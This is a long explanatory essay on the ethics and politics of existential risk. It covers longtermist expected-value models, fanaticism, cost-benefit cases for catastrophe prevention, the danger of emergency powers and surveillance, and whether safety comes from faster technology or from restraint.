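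Thorstad also tried assumptions more favourable to longtermists. If the risk is one in six per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.6 times the value of the present century when the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, counting this century as the first. It is worth 6.6 times the present century's value when value grows with the square of that number. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth only 0.67 times the value of one century.

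### The time of perils

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, suggested that civilisations pass through a dangerous period after they acquire powerful technology, and that those which learn to control it become safe. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk per century then falls to s, a cut of f in this century's risk is worth:

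fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is always less than v. The part after it, which can be enormous, is the improved chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table gives the value of a 10% cut when the present risk is one in six.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
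|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 13.9v | 3.3v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 139v | 32v | 0.1v |

The founding case therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is extremely low. To survive for a billion years, humanity would need a risk of around one in ten million per century.

Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall this much. One, which Sagan and Ord both give, is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom would lower the risk by such a large amount. For instance, if nations acted as one, they would care about everyone's safety, not just their own citizens'. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so for them this would make safety at most twenty times as important.

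Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from economics that people should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a safety sector, and under some conditions it eventually approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the greatest risks come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can also be dangerous. A system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, although each country has an incentive to let others pay for safety. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, suspected that the model depends mainly on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

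The remaining argument is that people on several planets would be hard to wipe out. Thorstad accepts this for asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. A hostile superintelligence or a deliberately spread pathogen could probably reach Mars, and settlements around other stars are many centuries away at best. Rendall (2024), who criticizes Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees that humanity needs some kind of "game-changer" to survive in the long run.

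Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most to many longtermists, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks, because he says it is too complicated for one paper. This is a large gap, since AI accounts for most of Ord's one-in-six estimate. A superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted might well make later centuries much safer. It might also help whoever controlled it to make new weapons, so whether the dangerous period ends depends on who controls the technology as well as on the technology itself.

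### Tiny chances of enormous value

Longtermists don't need to be confident that the time of perils will end. Suppose someone gives only a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century. If that happens, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 139,000v, where v is the value of one century. Multiplied by 1%, that is still about 1,400v, so this unlikely scenario accounts for nearly all of the expected value.

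Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that a chance of a large enough gain is better than a certain, modest good, however small the chance. A probability of 1% is not especially small, but the same reasoning applies to one in a trillion if the possible future is large enough. Bostrom's calculation with 10⁵² lives is an example.

Fanaticism is hard to avoid without accepting something else that seems wrong. Most people would give up the certainty of saving a million people for a 99% chance of saving ten million. Suppose they can keep making such trades, each time multiplying the number of people by ten and losing a hundredth of their remaining chance. Each trade looks as good as the last, but after 1,400 trades they have less than one chance in a million of saving anybody. To avoid that result, they must refuse a trade that looks just like the one before it, or deny that a series of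 improvements leaves them better off.

Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. Any threshold seems arbitrary, and groups whose members follow the rule can make serious mistakes. If a million donors could each lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, each might ignore their own contribution, although together they would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

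The problem is therefore most serious for small projects and unlikely hazards. A government that could lower a one-in-six risk by one percentage point would not be relying on a tiny probability, and ordinary concern for its own citizens would be enough to justify a large budget.

### Counting only present lives

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use the same cost-benefit method that American agencies apply to road safety.

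They begin with Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one of these events, or about 1.85% per decade. They assume that each event would kill at least five billion of a world population of up to nine billion. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

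Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures, including pathogen monitoring, better protective equipment, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their cautious calculation is:

- **Lives saved:** about 181,500 Americans in expectation, out of 330 million.
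- **Value:** $1.27 trillion, at $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses.
- **Value after discounting:** $646 billion, at 7% a year for ten years.
- **Share for Americans alive today:** about 80%, or $517 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs even if we count only the benefits to living Americans. They are more than twenty times the costs, assuming the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points.

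The weakest figure is the reduction in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The figure is plausible, but on their cautious assumptions the package fails a cost-benefit test for living Americans if the true reduction is below about 0.08 points. Their preferred 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of the decade's risk, which is a lot to expect from arms control and research grants. They also count every full-scale nuclear war as killing at least five billion people, although one of them thinks a nuclear winter is less likely than some climate models indicate.

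The case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it can rely on experience. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If a pandemic this costly happens once a century, the annual chance is 1%, and lowering it to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost less than that.

They also think governments should not go further on longtermist grounds. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. They expect the extra spending to achieve little, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each one leaves less risk for the next to reduce. If safer laboratories and early detection would each halve a 1% risk, the first one adopted would remove half a percentage point and the second a quarter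 of a point.

### Which priorities depend on future lives

The table compares four priorities under different assumptions. The last two columns count future people as much as present ones.

| Priority | Only present people count | Risk stays at one in six per century | Risk soon falls close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and containing new pathogens | High | High | Very high |
| Making advanced AI safe | High, if the risk this century is near Ord's estimate | High on the same condition | Very high, even if the risk is much lower |
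| Preventing nuclear war | High | High | High, but below AI and pandemics |
| Refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild | Very low | Modest | High |

Pandemics, AI and nuclear war could each kill billions of people now alive, so work on them can be justified without a theory about unborn people. Their ranking, however, depends on how much weight future lives get. Ord thought a full-scale nuclear war was fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one, so nuclear war ranks lower when the long-term future matters most. Someone who counts only present people has no reason to move money away from nuclear war because of that difference.

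The case for refuges depends much more on the value of future generations, since a shelter for a thousand people would save very few of today's eight billion. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much the future is worth to them. They think extensive refuges could be funded if Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, which would raise $1.65 billion annually.

Very expensive measures with tiny effects need the strongest assumptions to justify them. Suppose a government could spend $1 trillion to lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Counting only people alive now, the spending would save eight lives in expectation, at $125 billion each. Counting future generations too, it would save about fifty if the risk stays at one in six per century. If 10¹⁶ people will live provided that humanity survives this century, it would save ten million, at $100,000 each,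 which would be a bargain by the standards of American road safety.

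## Whether talk of existential threats invites emergency powers

If preventing extinction is worth a great deal of money, it might also seem worth some loss of freedom. Nine in ten national constitutions let governments take extra powers in an emergency, and 99 governments declared one during the first wave of Covid in spring 2020. Cremer and Kemp fear that a government could justify much more extreme measures if it believed, or pretended to believe, that it was saving the species.

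### How a danger becomes a matter of security

Terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. Road accidents killed about 42,000 Americans that year, but only the attacks led to a war and a new surveillance law. A theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) helps to explain such differences. They argued that a danger becomes a security issue when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience whose support matters accepts this. The authorities can then do things that people would normally reject. *Security* calls this process securitisation, "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules" (quoted in *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, an essay on climate policy).

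The table applies the theory to the 2001 attacks and to warnings about AI.

| | After the 2001 attacks | Extinction risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | President George W. Bush | Scientists, campaigners and heads of AI companies |
| What they call threatened | The United States | Humanity |
| Who has to accept it | Congress and American voters | The governments of the most powerful states |
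| Exceptional measures | The Patriot Act, which became law within 45 days | A worldwide halt to superintelligence, enforced if necessary by military action |

The theory applies to real dangers as well as imaginary ones. If the audience is unconvinced, the attempt fails, however real the danger is.

Nobody has a mandate to speak for humanity, and no parliament can accept or refuse exceptional measures on its behalf. In *Existential security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears nevertheless wanted security policy to protect humankind as a whole. He thought national security policy could make the greatest dangers worse. For example, a state that builds nuclear weapons to protect itself from a rival adds to the risk of a war that would destroy both. Sears proposed mutual restraint between states and making societies better able to withstand disasters. Mutual restraint limits what governments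 may do, so his proposal is not the kind of securitisation that worries critics most, which gives governments emergency powers.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that "humanity" can simply replace "the nation" in security policy. In practice, powerful states would decide what humanity needs and how to protect it, and might pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". An American officer had earlier made this kind of appeal to humanity when he told the Bikini islanders that nuclear tests were for the good of mankind.

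Some critics distinguish threats from risks. An army at the border is a threat, and people can see when it has gone. A risk is only a possibility of future harm, so the risk of an engineered pandemic may never end. If governments respond to risks as they do to threats, exceptional measures could last indefinitely.

Hobson and Corry give good reasons for caution but do not show how often talk of existential threats leads to emergency powers. They also credit Sears with raising the subject openly when others in the field had assumed that security is good. Sears came to share some of their worry. Belfield's tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), written after Sears died that year, quotes him as saying that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference".

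### Bostrom's urn

Critics who fear authoritarian remedies usually cite Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point invent a technology that will almost certainly devastate it unless the world is much better governed. Today states can't reliably stop their citizens from secretly doing something very destructive, and no institution can reliably stop states. There are also always a few people who would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom described four kinds of vulnerability.

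| Vulnerability | Example | What might protect the world |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials | Extremely effective preventive policing |
| Safe first strike | A state can destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Millions of people each do a little harm, which adds up to a catastrophe | Global governance |
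| Surprising strangelets | A scientific experiment has a disastrous effect that nobody foresaw | Caution, and international agreement about risky research |

Only the first kind of threat, a highly destructive weapon that individuals could easily make, clearly calls for watching everybody. If one person in a million wanted to use an easily made nuclear bomb, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious behaviour and alert "freedom officers", who could send drones or police.

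Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call this his "preferred solution". He offered the tag as an illustration of what extreme policing might involve, and warned that such a system could help despots stay in power. He argued only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis was false, and concluded that it gives people a reason to want much stronger policing and global governance, though other reasons might outweigh it.

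Bostrom's paper gives policy advice, although some defenders suggest it is just a thought experiment. In a box headed "Policy Implications", he wrote that protection against some inventions would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that it might have to exist before the invention did. In a version for general readers, he and a co-author asked people with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". The advice is conditional, but a government could easily drop the conditions.

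Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks more directly recommends that states be ready, as a last resort, to attack a country that insists on developing a technology that could destroy the biosphere, such as self-replicating robots. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows what can go wrong with preventive war. The United States and its allies justified the invasion largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it turned out not to have.

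Founders of the field can't ignore the dangers of emergency powers without contradicting themselves, because they count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's maxipok rule would reject worldwide surveillance if it removed a 1% risk of extinction but had a 2% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny. In the 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan warned that fear of other catastrophes could help bring about a totalitarian world government. He guessed a 5% chance that one would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Bostrom and his critics therefore disagree mainly about probabilities, for which neither side has good evidence.

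### The Stomp Reflex and the power to launch

Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of using emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide what they are doing. They point to the Weimar Republic, where government by emergency decree had become normal before Hitler took office. They also object to the usual justification for such powers, that the public will panic. Disaster researchers find that mass panic is largely a myth and that panic among officials is a greater danger.

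Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence of how a democracy responds to a threat this large, and Cremer and Kemp find that evidence discouraging. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and seventy million people would be dead within twenty-five minutes. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argued that this arrangement violates the American constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. She also thought it breaks the social contract, because citizens lose any say over mass killing. Fear of nuclear war also led to unprecedented official secrecy, which made it harder for the public to object.

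Defenders of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons usually argue that a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, too soon for Congress to debate and vote. This is a reason to let a president retaliate quickly, but it doesn't justify letting one person start a nuclear war. Since 2016, members of Congress have introduced bills that would require a declaration of war before a first strike, but none has passed.

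The word "monarchy" also makes the history sound more one-sided than it was. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, Harry Truman ordered the military not to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. Presidential control therefore began partly as a restraint on generals. It became far more dangerous once the president had thousands of weapons and only minutes to decide whether to use them.

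### Do emergency powers save lives?

Cremer and Kemp also cite a study by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who reported that the more powers a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in natural disasters of similar severity. Bjørnskov and Voigt restated this result in a later book chapter, *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (2024).

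The original analysis covered 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, using only years in which a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. The economists scored each constitution on how easily a government could declare an emergency and on the powers this gave it, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared death tolls, allowing for the number of people affected, national income, population and type of government. The power to suspend rights was most clearly linked to more deaths. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no significant difference overall.

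Cremer and Kemp describe this as a finding about how many emergency provisions an executive uses, but the economists measured what constitutions permit. The results were much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which makes it harder to blame the use of emergency powers for the deaths. Perhaps countries whose constitutions allow sweeping powers also tend to have careless or corrupt governments, and the controls did not fully capture this. The study is fairly good evidence against assuming that such powers save lives, but weaker evidence that they cause deaths. It also provides little evidence about preventing a disaster that has never happened.

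Governments break their own emergency rules fairly often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, about one in seven. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did.

During the pandemic, however, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law went with a higher risk of them. This may be because democracies usually have stricter rules, while autocrats can often do the same things legally. Even so, a democratic constitution is clearly not enough to keep a frightened government within the law.

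### How often warnings to all humanity have worked

Governments can also do too little. In his doctoral dissertation, summarised in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears asked why states so often fail to act together against dangers to everyone. He examined ten attempts to get the great powers to treat something as a threat to humanity and judged four at least partly successful.

| At least partly successful | Failed |
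|---|---|
| Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons | International control of atomic energy |
| Banning biological weapons | Banning nuclear weapons |
| Responding to the risk of nuclear winter | Global warming |
| Protecting the ozone layer | The "climate emergency" |
| | Biodiversity loss |
| | Artificial intelligence |

Other scholars dispute some of the successes. Belfield doubts that the ban on biological weapons should count, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. But he thinks the control of anti-ballistic missiles should be added to the list. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt concerning nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. If they are right, and Belfield is right about biological weapons, only the ozone layer remains of the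 original four successes. Four of the ten cases concern nuclear weapons and two concern climate change, so the cases overlap and four in ten is not a general success rate.

Sears thought these attempts fail when fear of a rival outweighs fear of the common danger. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. The article it summarises, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), adds that by the time most people recognised the danger, governments relied on the bomb and it had become hard to give up. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they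 saw nothing they could do about it.

Inaction looks like the more common failure, at least between states, but a government can fail to act on a threat and still take too much power because of it. The great powers failed to bring nuclear weapons under common control, yet the United States concentrated power in the presidency and expanded official secrecy. People who want more action therefore have to consider what kind of action. The 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer limited what companies could produce and required no emergency powers over citizens. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly recommends repairing relations between the great powers to reduce nuclear risk.

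### Laws on catastrophic AI risk

The main laws on catastrophic AI risk that were signed or took effect in 2025 went through ordinary legislatures. California's law, signed that September and in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December. The European Union's rules for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025, more than a year after its parliament passed them. Companies can challenge all these measures in court, and none of them suspends citizens' rights.

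American presidents have come closer to using emergency powers. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make AI developers report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that the country was in a race with its adversaries. This use of executive power to weaken regulation in the name of national competition is much what Sears would have predicted.

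Some people who take superintelligence seriously encourage this national framing. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner called superintelligence a matter of national security and argued that the United States must stay ahead of China. Warnings about AI can therefore be used to justify building it faster and under military secrecy.

These laws are only a limited test of the Stomp Reflex, because legislators wrote them before any AI catastrophe had happened. The Patriot Act, by contrast, became law a few weeks after the September 11 attacks killed thousands of people. Nobody knows how governments would react to an AI system that had done comparable harm.

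### Safeguards

Time limits are the most obvious safeguard, but they often fail if renewal is easy. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it in 2025.

South Africa's constitution makes it harder to renew a state of emergency, which ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly votes to extend it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60%. Courts can rule on whether the emergency is valid, and the government can't suspend certain rights. This protection of rights is consistent with the disaster study, in which the power to suspend rights had the clearest link with deaths.

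Most emergency constitutions include a way to monitor the executive, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. This monitoring works only if legislators and judges can meet and people obey them. When South Korea's president declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, members of parliament climbed fences to get past police and voted it down within three hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

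Public review is harder when the evidence is dangerous, such as a recipe for a pathogen. A government could show such evidence to judges and opposition legislators under an oath of secrecy, and publish its general reasons and the results afterwards. Cremer and Kemp want citizens to approve policies against existential risk, and even Bostrom's imaginary freedom officers work under close supervision, so both sides accept that the authorities need oversight.

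All these safeguards suit a temporary emergency. If anybody could make a weapon of mass destruction at home, the danger would last as long as people remembered how. Parliament could vote every few months on whether to continue the surveillance, but the vote would mean little unless members could refuse, and on Bostrom's assumptions a single lapse might be enough for a catastrophe. Anyone who accepts those assumptions has to either let voters end the surveillance, and accept the danger that they will, or make it impossible for anyone to end.

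## Whether safety lies in more technology or in restraint

If nobody ever learned how to make weapons of mass destruction at home, governments would not need to watch everyone for them. In 2002 Bostrom thought that such restraint would usually fail, and that too much of it would itself be a disaster. He blamed advanced technology for the greatest existential risks, but he also counted permanent stagnation as an existential disaster, so he concluded that without technology humanity's chances of avoiding such a disaster would be "nil".

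That conclusion follows from his definition, not from evidence about what might kill people. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If those were the only dangers, humanity could expect to last at least 870,000 years. Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers who blame emerging technology for most of the risk so rarely study how to stop that technology.

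### Would somebody build it anyway?

One answer to calls for restraint is that nobody can permanently stop technological development. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that unless science and technology effectively cease, humanity will eventually gain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

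Bostrom reasoned that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop. A government can refuse to fund one line of research, but better instruments and knowledge from other fields may eventually make that research so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. He did not claim that history had to follow one path, and he accepted that people may gain a capability and never use it. He also named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology may be physically possible but too difficult for anyone to develop, or people may continue doing research and still never develop something they could have.

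The second exception is what supporters of a permanent ban hope to achieve, so the conjecture amounts to a prediction that they will fail. It also has no time limit, so it could still be true if a ban delayed a weapon by 300 years and protected about ten generations.

A more specific argument is that states that refuse a technology with large military or economic advantages may lose wars or markets to rivals that build it. Cremer and Kemp call this view more sophisticated than simple determinism but point to exceptions. They write that early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines, but capitalists chose steam because they could put it in towns full of people desperate for work. So the better machine isn't always adopted, but the factory owners still chose the more profitable one, as one would expect if competition drives adoption.

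Believing that a technology is inevitable can also change what people do about it. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil in about 2006 and thinking that perhaps people shouldn't develop such dangerous technologies. Kurzweil persuaded Torres that technology was "a juggernaut that, as such, nothing can stop". Torres embraced the singularity and later worked as Kurzweil's research assistant, but now rejects the claim of inevitability. If many engineers reason as Torres once did, their belief that a technology is inevitable makes it more likely to be built.

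### Choosing the order of inventions

Bostrom's alternative in 2002 was differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people. He wanted vaccines, protective gear and sensors to arrive before new biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanobots before the nanobots themselves. He thought it "probably impossible" to stop people from developing anything that promised large profits. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few cheats do little harm, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots could be fatal.

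Differential development needs less cooperation than a ban. One country can develop a vaccine without anyone else's agreement, and the vaccine still works if somebody cheats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if AI could soon transform the world. It also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that prohibiting technology was "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age".

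Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which unbuilt technologies will be more dangerous. They also doubt that finely adjusting the speed of many linked technologies around the world would be easier than a ban.

Bostrom's ranking supports the first objection. In 2002 he thought it better to develop superintelligence early, because it could help with other risks and people would have to face its dangers eventually. By 2020 Ord rated AI the greatest danger. Safety research can also speed up a dangerous technology. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method that grew partly out of AI safety work, helped make ChatGPT a hugely popular product.

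The objection is weaker when people already know what a technology does. They can tell without a forecast that a better mask is safer than a deadlier virus. Bans and differential development are also less opposed than Cremer and Kemp suggest, since a ban is the strongest way to slow a technology down. Their criticism of how the field has used differential development is stronger. Ord acknowledged in *The Precipice* that slowing AI could reduce the risk, but they point out that he recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than a moratorium.

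### The argument that growth makes people safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further and argue that faster technological progress in general would probably reduce the total risk. In a passage quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner writes that "it is stagnation that is risky".

The first argument for advancing technology faster is that people already live with nuclear weapons and dangerous biology, so every year at today's level of technology adds some risk. If a safer level lies ahead, reaching it sooner means fewer dangerous years.

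Suppose humanity has to get through 50 years with a 0.1% risk of extinction per year and then 50 years with a 0.3% risk, after which it is safe. Its chance of survival is 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.997⁵⁰, or about 82%. If technology advanced twice as fast, each stage would last only 25 years, and the chance would rise to about 90%. If technology stayed at today's level forever, humanity would avoid the more dangerous stage, but it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and would almost certainly die out eventually.

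Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "state risk", because it comes from the state of technology at a given time. "Transition risk" comes from the act of inventing, as when someone draws a ball from Bostrom's urn. If humanity makes ten more dangerous inventions, each with a 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.98¹⁰, again about 82%, whether the inventions take ten years or a thousand.

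| Policy | Long-run survival if the danger is state risk | Long-run survival if the danger is transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the present speed | 82% | 82% |
| Go twice as fast | 90% | 82% |
| Stop for 50 years, then continue | 78% | 82% |
| Stop for 50 years and use them to halve the 0.3% yearly risk, or the risk of each invention | 84% | 90% |
| Stop for ever | Close to 0 | 100% |

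Even under the assumptions that favour growth, a pause can make humanity safer if people use the time well. Going faster also shifts danger towards people now alive. With state risk, the chance of extinction in the next 50 years is about 5% at the present speed and 10% at twice that speed, although doubling the speed lowers the total risk. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument for speed fails if the peak of risk is high enough. This objection is wrong about total risk if humanity has to pass the peak anyway, but it is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about people living today.

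The second argument, an early version of which Thorstad criticised, explains why the danger might fall at all. Richer people sacrifice more for safety, so risk rises at first and falls later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists draw for pollution. In their model, the risk per year is:

δ = δ̄ × Aᵅ × xᵝ

The risk is δ̄A^α x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving up for safety, and δ̄ is a constant. In the example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they instead hold consumption at its old level and put the extra output into safety, x halves, and the risk is multiplied by 2 × (½)², or ½.

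One model assumes that today's risk is 0.1% per year and economic growth is 2%, with the other numbers chosen so that risk begins to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding a catastrophe of its own making. A sudden ten-year advance in all technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The optimistic result depends on several assumptions:

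- Extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly as people get richer. If it doesn't, even the best policy leaves eventual catastrophe certain.
- People can reduce the risk by spending all their extra output on safety, without consuming less than before.
- Governments strike the best balance between consumption and safety, although they may care little about the distant future.
- All technologies speed up together.

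The last two are the hardest to accept. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which safety measures improve at their own pace, and accelerating other technology turns possible survival into certain catastrophe. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post about an early version of the model, objected that fear of conquest can make states spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if the values of powerful AI systems become fixed before anyone realises that consumption increases the risk, nobody may take the necessary precautions.

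Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result, but they stress that the result is not an argument against regulation, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing about severe regulation sooner. The revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

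Some readers have taken this as a case against caution. The business blog 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) tells executives that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure", although it also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation that faster growth can increase transition risk. Building the first superintelligence looks more like that kind of risk, a dangerous experiment, than like the ongoing risk of keeping missiles in their silos for another year. The model therefore gives the least support for speed on AI, which Ord considered the greatest danger.

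### Three things that governments gave up

Governments have renounced some technologies that they knew how to build, so technology is not unstoppable. Cremer and Kemp give the example of weather warfare. Biological weapons and human cloning are other well-known cases.

| | Weather warfare | Biological weapons | Cloning people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments renounced | Hostile use of environmental modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Developing, making and stockpiling the weapons | Creating babies by cloning |
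| Main rule | A 1976 convention | A 1972 convention | National bans in dozens of countries, but no binding global treaty |
| Cost of restraint | Low, since the military value was doubtful | Low for states with nuclear weapons | Low, since infertile couples have other treatments |
| Cheating | None confirmed | A vast secret Soviet programme, among others | None confirmed |
| What continues | Peaceful cloud seeding | Research on vaccines and defences | Cloning of animals, and of human embryos for research |

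From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Cremer and Kemp write that the 1976 convention on environmental modification seems to have curtailed further research. But the convention restricts hostile use, not research, and the United States had stopped its flights four years earlier. China now runs a very large programme to make rain for farming, which means that much of the knowledge survives.

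The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, which has never had inspectors, and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to break it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

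Human cloning is the clearest success of restraint. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably feasible, yet nobody has credibly reported doing it. But a cloned baby would give no state an advantage over its rivals.

These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence that states will give up something valuable, because restraint required little sacrifice in all three, and a superpower cheated in the case where military rivalry was strongest. Governments do sometimes renounce valuable technologies despite economic pressure, but doing so can kill people. Germany, a rich democracy, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, and economists estimate that replacing nuclear power with coal caused hundreds of extra deaths a year.

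Bostrom's doubts about bans applied mainly to technologies that "do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". Today's most advanced AI does rely on large plants, because companies train it in enormous data centres with chips that very few factories can make. Inspectors could find these facilities far more easily than a freezer of anthrax. But AI is worth much more to governments and companies than cloud seeding was, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result.

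### Degrowth is a different proposal

In the forum debate about their paper, some readers accused Cremer and Kemp of hinting at degrowth because they had suggested that some people might accept a future without industry. One commenter replied that a future in which 48.6% of children die would be abhorrent. Another answered that stopping a particular technology need not mean degrowth, citing bans on government use of facial recognition.

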